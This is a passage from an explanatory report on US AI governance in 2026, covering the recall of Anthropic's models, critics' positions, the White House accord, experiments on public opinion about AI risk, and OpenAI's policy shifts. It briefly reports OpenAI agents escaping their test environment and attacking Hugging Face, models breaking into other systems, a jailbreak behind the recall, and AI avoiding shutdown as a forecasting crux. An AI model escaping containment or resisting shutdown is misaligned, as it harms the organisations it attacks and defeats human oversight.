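At the start of December 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado or on the trade commission's theory. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. California's law remains in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

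## How each camp reacted when Washington began holding back models in 2026

While Congress argued over what the states could do, the Trump administration began deciding when Americans could use the newest AI models. Because Trump had promised deregulation, this was an unusual test of people's principles. A libertarian could object to any government holding back models, while a progressive could object to the Trump administration in particular having that power.

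### From a voluntary review to a recall

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. The administration later walked back his comments, according to the Out of Control newsletter's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* On 22 May, Politico published a draft order that would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. Trump put off signing it after companies and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump said he delayed it because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

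The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and may help officials choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified test of hacking ability, which does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

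Trump also stated that nothing in the section on releases authorised a mandatory licence. But officials could still use other laws to stop a model, and another clause preserved the powers agencies already had.

Ten days later they used one. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5,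 could do the same work. Outsiders had no official evaluation to check this account against.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use the models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Lawfare notes that officials had never before enforced export controls to govern access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, so the Harvard Law Review considers export-control law a strained fit.

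OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners it had identified to the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

The Commerce Department had already lifted its restrictions on Anthropic on 30 June. Fable came back with new safeguards and routed more requests to weaker models.

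The June order also set a 1 August deadline for a framework for future reviews. On 4 August officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

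### Similar complaints, different reasons

Most critics agreed that the voluntary system was really a licence, but they disagreed about what was wrong with it. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), from the Cato Institute, argued that the system might be worse than an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration has to follow an established process and decide on technical grounds, with oversight from Congress. Under a vetting system set up by Congress, officials would have to publish their reasons and companies could appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately with the White House to get its models back.

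Londoño still thinks an FDA for AI would be a bad idea. In the worked example, the man who distrusts the state put the chance of abuse under licensing at 6%, which made its total risk 9%, compared with 6% for the open market. If he put the chance of abuse under this secret system at 10% (another invented number), its total risk would be 13%. He could therefore consider the secret system worse than licensing and still oppose licensing.

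Other free-market writers took a similar view. The day after the recall, Frazier (2026) described it as arbitrary power in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the administration had imposed the approval system it had disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary framework.

Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* on 26 June that he had expected the order to create an involuntary licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. He complained that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. This is a serious problem because a company can't earn a licence by taking precautions if it doesn't know which ones are required.

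Ball also thought the recall made little sense as national security policy. In Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he pointed out that the administration was loosening controls on selling advanced chips to China while it cut off friendly governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. One of the models he defended belonged to his future employer, but his criticisms of secret approval fit his earlier writing.

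Progressives at the Center for American Progress were more worried about who was using the power. Their article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only" and warned that the president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It also warned that he could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. But it accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

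The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, saw the recall as part of the administration's retaliation against Anthropic for limiting what the Pentagon could do with its models. A judge had already blocked earlier sanctions. If EFF is right, a good licensing law would not be enough, since officials could punish the company in other ways. But Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the limits on GPT-5.6 to show that officials were not singling Anthropic out. He seems right that the policy was wider than a feud. Still, officials asked OpenAI to comply but ordered Anthropic to do so at once, so the feud may have shaped how they treated Anthropic.

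Safety advocates had wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. In May the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote that Mythos could have wreaked havoc and that only Anthropic's decision not to release it broadly had prevented this. When the government did block a release, Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the decision did not come from a clear process free of favouritism. Carson helped found Public First, the super PAC network tied to a non-profit that Anthropic has funded, so he has a reason to defend the company. But he also said the government must be able to block models in extraordinary situations, a power that would apply to Anthropic's rivals too.

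People who mainly care about national security disagreed about the June order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought it was too weak. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* blamed the influence of technology executives for the delay and the softer language. But some populists thought the order already gave officials too much. Blaze Media's *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) warned readers about handing the technology to the "deep-state bureaucracy", even under a president most of them had presumably voted for, but conceded that this time there might be no choice.

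Foreign governments and companies had another reason to object, because they lost the models without any say. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global governance. An internationalist would see the recall as a good argument for shared rules.

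### What the critics would put in its place

Few of the critics wanted the government to have no role at all. The table shows what five of them proposed.

| Critic | Power they would accept | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Londoño | Oversight of significant risks only | Regulators acting under a statute, with constitutional checks |
| Ball | Certifying auditors, who check whole companies instead of single models | Private auditors and the officials who certify them |
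| Center for American Progress | Temporary restrictions on a model | The president, subject to disclosure, the courts and perhaps a vote of Congress |
| ARI | Blocking a model in extraordinary situations | The federal government, under clear rules |
| Anthropic | Blocking unsafe releases | The government, through a transparent process set by statute |

Ball's plan differs most from the others because it gives the job of judging laboratories to private organisations. According to a summary by SmarterX, a company that trains people to use AI, these organisations would check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. A laboratory could therefore pass by following a weak framework, and California's SB 53 has the same weakness.

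The others ask for similar statutes, but they would probably disagree if Congress passed nothing and they had to choose between the power the administration was already using and no power at all. Londoño would probably choose no power, since he thinks even a formal licence goes too far. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe might reluctantly keep the current system. The Center for American Progress would have to decide whether it fears the models or this president more. Asking critics to rank these options would reveal more about their principles than asking whether they liked the recall.

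### Who stayed consistent

Of all the camps, the administration is the hardest to reconcile with its earlier statements. In May 2025 it said Biden's rule on exporting AI would have burdened companies with new regulation, according to Just Security. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Trump signed the June order, the White House posted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. Ten days later, the administration was deciding who could use an AI model.

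Mythos may have convinced officials that AI was more dangerous than they had thought, which would be a good reason to restrict it, even for people who dislike regulation. But they could have said so and asked Congress for the power. Instead they kept calling the system voluntary while clearing models one at a time, which suggests that they objected less to controlling AI companies than to rules that would bind officials themselves.

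The free-market critics come out better, because they criticised a Republican administration that shares many of their goals. The newsletter Out of Control opposed Hassett's licensing idea and then the recall. Before either the order or the recall, a writer for the Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, urged Congress to lead, because executive actions might lack clear legal authority. The same writer accepted that the newest models could help unskilled attackers.

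Londoño defended the voluntary system in May, but by July he was asking Congress for a system of oversight. He distrusted officials as much as before, and he had now seen them turn a voluntary system into a compulsory one. A person weighing the risks should respond to new information like this about the government.

The Center for American Progress had also written before that the executive branch might need to act against a dangerous model, so its position is consistent. But a progressive group loses nothing by criticising Trump, so its response is weaker evidence of principle than Cato's. The limits it proposes would apply to Democratic presidents too, though. Biden also issued his 2023 AI order without a new statute, but the group describes the duties in that order as small by comparison. A better test will come when a president it supports holds back a model.

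Supporters of export controls could oppose the recall without contradicting themselves. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, asked for licences and better tracking of advanced chips to keep the chips away from rogue actors. An order that cuts off a British bank or a Canadian engineer working in California does little to serve that purpose.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

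After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, Trump chose a gentler approach. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would then check the company. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no legal duties.

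The accord gives each critic a little of what they wanted. Ball wanted outside auditors, but companies can choose their own, and the auditors have no common test to use, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Londoño complained in August that the government didn't publish its evaluations (Cato Institute, *Cato's Londoño*, 2026). Under the accord, auditors report to the company's board, and nobody has promised to publish the reports. The accord does not limit the export-control powers that the administration used in June, so the Center for American Progress's main complaint would still stand.

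The companies got the least restrictive arrangement available. Mark Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step", and a conservative news site described it as an attempt to avoid "the heavy hand of regulation" (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). Anthropic could sign and still ask for a law, because the signatories agreed that it might one day make sense to write the commitments into law.

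The Super Intelligence Force soon made the arrangement sound less voluntary. Its members adopted a charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). They told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California can fine a company that fails to report a serious incident. The Force has no comparable statute, but after what happened in June, companies have good reason to report anyway. A voluntary request can become de facto licensing in this way, though so far the Force has asked for information, not a veto.

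Trump said the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). This might ease the populists' fear of a closed bureaucracy, but having a national intelligence director as chair probably won't. Libertarians have a further reason to worry about the Justice Department's new task force. Besides being the department's main contact with the Force, it will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its remit includes supporting innovation "without burdensome regulation", so prosecutors may use this power sparingly, but nothing in the accord would protect a company if they didn't.

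On 3 December officials met the signatories to set deadlines. According to CNA, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. In August the Center for American Progress had called for Congress to hold hearings on the June restrictions, and for the next Congress to hold them if the current one refused. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the companies' dealings with Trump as well.

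## Do arguments about AI risk change minds? The experiments

Londoño asked Congress for more oversight after he saw officials turn a voluntary system into a compulsory one. He seems to have weighed the evidence, but we can't know what he would have said without the recall. Experimenters can study this kind of question with ordinary people by giving them the same evidence in different settings and comparing their answers. Few have done this with catastrophic AI risk, so some of the best evidence comes from research on climate change, self-driving cars and jobs.

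### Two theories of fitting

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the way of life they favour. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, developed this into a theory called cultural cognition and wrote survey questions to test it. Some measure whether people think society should look after individuals or individuals should look after themselves, and others measure whether people accept differences of rank and wealth or want to reduce them.

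Kahan's explanation is mostly social. An ordinary person can do almost nothing about climate change, so she loses little by being wrong about it, but she may lose friends by disagreeing with them. She therefore tends to trust the experts and evidence that support her group's view. On AI, the theory suggests that people who admire entrepreneurs will doubt that companies could cause a catastrophe, and that people who resent inequality will readily believe it. The theory is less helpful for predicting the views of populists such as Hawley, who value tradition and distrust the companies.

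According to the solution aversion account, people instead doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy. Someone who hates regulation should then find the danger more believable as soon as she learns of a remedy she likes, even if her friends' opinions stay the same.

### The climate experiments

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, reported four studies. In the best known, everyone read a statement from the UN's climate panel that temperatures would rise this century and that humans were responsible. Some people also read a recommendation that the United States restrict emissions through regulation, while others also read that the country could profit by leading the world in green technology.

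According to Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about regulation accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the panel said, compared with 55% of those who read about green technology. Democrats' answers did not depend on which remedy they read about. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) gives 17% and 64% for the two groups of Republicans, probably because it reports answers to a different question.

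Liberals did the same thing when the subject was crime. *How solution aversion and global warming prescriptions polarize the climate debate* (2014) describes another of the studies, in which supporters of gun control read about violent home break-ins and played down the problem when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So people on both sides can doubt a problem when they dislike the remedy.

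Both results have a more charitable explanation. A Republican who reads a climate warning that leads straight to a call for regulation may suspect that an activist wrote it and chose facts that support regulation. This ordinary caution about a source would produce the same drop in belief as solution aversion.

A 2015 experiment by Kahan and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They gave people in the United States and England a news article about either geoengineering (altering the climate directly with technology) or limits on emissions, then asked them to judge a separate climate study. Those who had read about geoengineering were less divided along cultural lines over whether the study was sound. Because the article and the study were separate, suspicion of the study's source is a less likely explanation.

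Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Campbell and Kay's climate experiment. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that people who believed in climate change were more likely to support a carbon tax or an emissions-trading scheme, but the researchers noted that dislike of the policies might also lower belief in climate change. In 2024, other researchers failed to replicate a related finding about how partisans read climate data, according to *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, an entry in FORRT's replication database.

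That failure is a reason for caution about solution aversion, though it doesn't refute it. When researchers recently repeated a large sample of social science studies from 2009 to 2018, only about half replicated, and the typical effect was 60% smaller. As a rough guide, a reduction that large would shrink the 33-point gap among Republicans to about 13 points, which would still matter in politics.

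### Conservatives who see more risk in AI

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five survey experiments in which more conservative people were warier of AI, the opposite of what we would expect if conservatives simply protected business by playing down its dangers. In the first experiment, 400 Americans rated how risky it was to rely on AI for medical diagnosis and for driving cars. More socially conservative people saw more risk and felt less comfortable. These links were small, with conservatism alone explaining 2% of the variation in perceived medical risk and 5% for cars. When asked about AI in general, more conservative people still felt less comfortable, but the link with perceived risk was too weak to distinguish from chance.

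The difference between conservatives and liberals depended on the stakes of the task. Another 417 people said how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from diagnosing diseases to judging jokes. Conservatives trusted it slightly less than liberals with serious tasks, but not with trivial ones. In the third study, conservatism predicted how much risk people saw in a self-driving car, but not in a music recommender.

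These results don't contradict solution aversion, because nobody had proposed a remedy. A conservative could call a self-driving car dangerous without seeming to endorse a new federal agency.

Castelo and Ward then tried to persuade conservatives to accept AI in healthcare by appealing to values they tend to hold. Some people read that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people, and others that it would make good healthcare fairer. Conservatives supported medical AI about equally after either argument, but the first lowered liberals' average support from 7.90 to 7.07.

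In the last study, 200 conservatives read either a fairness argument or one that appealed to purity, patriotism and the American tradition of innovation. Their average support was 6.26 after the first and 6.23 after the second. This suggests that translating an argument into a political group's language may not be enough to win the group over. But Castelo and Ward tested arguments for AI, and warnings about AI might work differently.

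### Misreading the numbers

People might also resist evidence by misreading it. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this in two experiments with over 4,000 Germans. They showed people small tables of results and asked which of two systems had done better.

One table compared how human clerks and an AI system handled parking permits. The clerks had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones, while the AI had 202 and 41. The AI did better, satisfying 83% of its applicants compared with the clerks' 78%, but a hasty reader might compare only the numbers of satisfied applicants and favor the clerks. Other people saw the same numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", and some saw the numbers swapped so that the humans did better. Kahan had used a similar puzzle to study how Americans read evidence about gun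 control.

When the labels were neutral, people's feelings about AI made no difference to whether they got the permit question right. When one row was about AI, people whose feelings fitted the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels. Those whose feelings strongly clashed with it were over 20 points less likely. Feelings about AI had a similar effect in a puzzle about self-driving cars. In a puzzle about predicting whether prisoners would reoffend, people did worse when the right answer clashed with their feelings, but no better when it fitted them.

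Views about regulation had much less influence. Hemesath and Tepe asked participants whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Participants' views clearly affected accuracy only in the prisoner puzzle, where people were up to 15 points less likely to find the right answer if it clashed with their view. People therefore seem to have been protecting their feelings about the technology more than their beliefs about the state.

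Some participants may have been guessing rather than defending their beliefs. Only 52% got the permit question right, hardly better than chance, and someone who couldn't work out the table might reasonably guess from what they already believed about AI. In either case, publishing a model's test results might do little to change the minds of people who already like or dislike AI.

### What a short message does

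Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these experiments. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read a statement by an invented politician, while a comparison group read nothing. The politician said either that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, that they would reduce jobs and worsen working conditions, or that the future was uncertain.

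All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. In the comparison group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effect of the pessimistic statement was 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where it could be due to chance.

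People changed their views most when a statement contradicted what they already thought. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been gloomy about AI and jobs, and the pessimistic one increased worries about job losses mostly among people who had been hopeful. Battiston and colleagues used Kahan's worldview questions as well as a left-right scale, and reported no significant difference in the effects by political ideology. We would expect a difference if people were fitting the message to their politics.

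This suggests that people can listen to the other side, but the effects had disappeared two months later, when 2,991 of the same people answered again. By then Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so people had other things to think about. Reading a few paragraphs from an invented politician is also very different from hearing for years that AI is dangerous.

Support for particular policies matched the messages less closely. Every statement, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up technology companies. Perhaps reading anything about AI reminded people that they wanted something done. The pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition.

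For the question of fitting, the main weakness is that each prediction came with a matching policy. The pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, and the optimistic one promised to promote AI. No participant read a statement that predicted job losses and proposed a freer market, so the experiment can't show whether people judged the prediction or the promise.

In *Rage Against the Machine*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age people in Britain use generative AI. Those people liked the technology more afterwards and didn't feel more at risk, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. By contrast, beliefs and policy views changed together in a survey of 2,142 Americans by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. People who read about AI's benefits for the environment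 became both more optimistic about its environmental effects and less keen on regulation.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the fear of Gebru and others that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it might still distract politicians or journalists.

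### Eight weeks of argument

Longer arguments don't necessarily change minds more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week study in April and May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The other eleven were worried experts, recommended mainly by people in the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously.

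The sceptics and worried experts read background papers, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Even the small change among the experts had little to do with the sceptics. Six of them lowered their estimates, and three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

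The participants also looked for cruxes, which are events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and the chance of a certain event is 20%. He might raise his estimate of catastrophe to about 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The better questions about such events were roughly this informative for the sceptics.

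One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the nearly 23-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert. Faster economic growth from AI, a common subject of argument, wasn't a strong crux for either group.

Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought AI had about a 90% chance of exceeding humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried experts expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried experts put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts recalled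 that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

These starting assumptions play the same role as institutional priors, but they concern how the world changes rather than how governments behave. They aren't obviously left-wing or right-wing. One finding looks more like cultural cognition, since both groups said they would change their views a good deal if their own peers did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a respected colleague's change of mind would suggest new evidence.

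Neither group's forecasting record gives the other much reason to defer to it. In the earlier tournament that prompted the project, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured only beliefs about risk, but some comments suggest that agreeing on policy might have been easier. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one sceptic. Another thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance. People who reason this way could support the same licensing rule even if they disagree widely about the danger.

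### A real incident

The sceptics had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and ordinary Americans reacted in much the same way in the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the company held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

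In the July round, the script warned of catastrophe by citing Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

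This fits the idea that conservatives were judging the source. They may have wondered why a chief executive would call his own product dangerous, and an actual break-in would have removed that doubt. But the evidence is weak. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, had no comparison group, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. It was also looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. The participants compared the break-in to films such as *The Terminator*, so the vividness of the story may have moved them more than its value as evidence. An escape during a test is good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but weaker evidence that AI could wipe out humanity.

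The participants needed less persuading on policy. In July they had already supported six proposals, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included having the Energy Department test AI systems, requiring laboratories to report incidents and requiring a way to switch models off. Even after the August script, conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly. Participants had become more afraid of AI, but they still distrusted the same institutions.

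### Belief about the danger and choice of remedy

Two of the studies measured people's views of the danger from AI but not the policies they preferred. In some of the studies that measured both, views and policy preferences did not change together.

| Study | What people met | Their view of the danger | The policy they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and Ward | Arguments for medical AI | No change among conservatives | Not measured |
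| Hemesath and Tepe | Tables of AI's results | Measured only beforehand | Measured only beforehand |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's statement about jobs | No significant change in fear for their own jobs | Changed for a short time |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Use of generative AI | No increase in their sense of risk | More support for progressive social policy |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Messages about AI and the environment | More optimistic after good news | Less support for regulation after good news |
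| Rosenberg and colleagues | Eight weeks of debate | Almost no change | Not measured |
| Engagious | The story of a real break-in | More worried | Already in favour of specific rules |

None of these experiments asked people to choose between licensing, private auditors, open weights and a global agency. Battiston and colleagues came closest by including stronger regulation of AI and the breakup of technology monopolies in a list of nine policies. So even where a message changed what people wanted, it isn't clear that it moved anyone from one governance design to another.

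### The test nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have tested solution aversion on AI risk. Two American trials registered in 2026 measure related things. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) measures expectations about jobs and income alongside support for AI regulation. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, plans to have some participants think about their economic group and others about their cultural group, then see which causes they would give money to. Wang expects 600 to 800 participants, enough to detect only fairly large effects. Neither trial varies the remedy while keeping the danger the same.

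An experiment on solution aversion would first ask people about politics and institutions, then wait some weeks so that they had time to forget their answers. Everyone would then read the same account of the Hugging Face break-in. A random group would read nothing more, while each of the others would also read about one remedy, such as a federal licence, private auditors, a national project or a global agency. Finally, everyone would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and rate all the remedies.

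A libertarian who fits the pattern would rate the danger as smaller when the proposed remedy was licensing than when it was private auditors. Progressives would need to read about a remedy they dislike, such as industry self-regulation, and nationalists about the global agency. Including a group that read about no remedy would show whether a disliked remedy lowers belief in the danger or a welcome one raises it, which Campbell and Kay's comparison of two remedies doesn't show.

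The researchers would also have to rule out suspicion of the source. They could tell half the participants that an advocate proposed the remedy and the other half that a computer picked it at random from a list. Suppose libertarians put the chance of catastrophe at 10% when no remedy is proposed and at 6% when an advocate proposes a licence (both numbers are invented). If libertarians who are told a computer picked the licence say 10%, distrust of the advocate lowered the estimate. If they say 6%, the licence itself lowered it.

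If the true effect were as large as the 33 points among Republicans in the climate study, about 35 libertarians per remedy would be enough to detect it. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 400 per remedy. The researchers should also survey everyone again a few months later, since the effects that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

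## Who changed position, and what moved them

Sam Altman and other prominent people have argued about AI policy in public for years, so we can compare what they wanted at different dates and the reasons they gave. We can't test those reasons with a randomized experiment. Some came to think AI was more dangerous, and some began to trust a different institution to deal with it. Others changed only the remedy they preferred, and an election, a competitor or a company's interests may explain those changes better than their stated reasons do.

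### OpenAI: from licences to light rules and part of the way back

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above some level of ability, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also wanted developers to test models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

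On 8 May 2025 he returned to the Senate with a different message. According to Fortune (2025), he said America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He also said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing a model.

Altman didn't say that AI had turned out to be safer than he feared, so his estimate of the danger doesn't explain the change. Trump's election might explain it. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (March 2025) noted that the top AI companies had gone from begging for regulation to talking about beating China. Competition had also become fiercer since DeepSeek's release that January. However, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, before either event. It may already have been less keen on binding rules than Altman sounded in 2023, though SB 1047 was only a state bill.

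OpenAI then moved back in steps, starting before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By June, OpenAI supported the transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois in its published policy agenda. The company's motives were partly political. In January its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had urged midterm candidates to drop the labels "accelerationist" and "doomer", according to Semafor. In May he said that companies needed light regulation and that bad politics could crush them if they didn't share the wealth they created (Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026)).

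Days after the break-in became public, Altman was still presenting AI as a race between democracies and authoritarian states, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*.

The larger change came on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do, with common tests, independent assessment and incident reports. OpenAI had previously wanted states to leave AI to Congress, but it would now support state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills that day. Lehane admitted that the company hadn't endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of the "recent jump in capabilities". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills.

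OpenAI gave up little by making these endorsements. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, although the company hadn't endorsed it before Newsom signed it. His stated reasons were the abilities of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He didn't mention the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had an obvious interest in discussing capabilities in general rather than its own accident, so his explanation may be incomplete.

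Altman went further a few days later. Responding to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, he said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also said that pacing didn't mean stopping, and that companies shouldn't wait for a law before starting (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*).

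On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they argued that people might be unable to control even a system with perfectly good aims if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the models. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text.

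This is close to what Altman wanted in 2023, but it is less clear who would judge. He proposed a federal agency that could grant licences, while the new thresholds depend on "shared standards" between laboratories. OpenAI does want Congress to require independent assessment, so the two plans could fit together, but the company hasn't gone back to asking for licensing.

#### What Altman didn't give up

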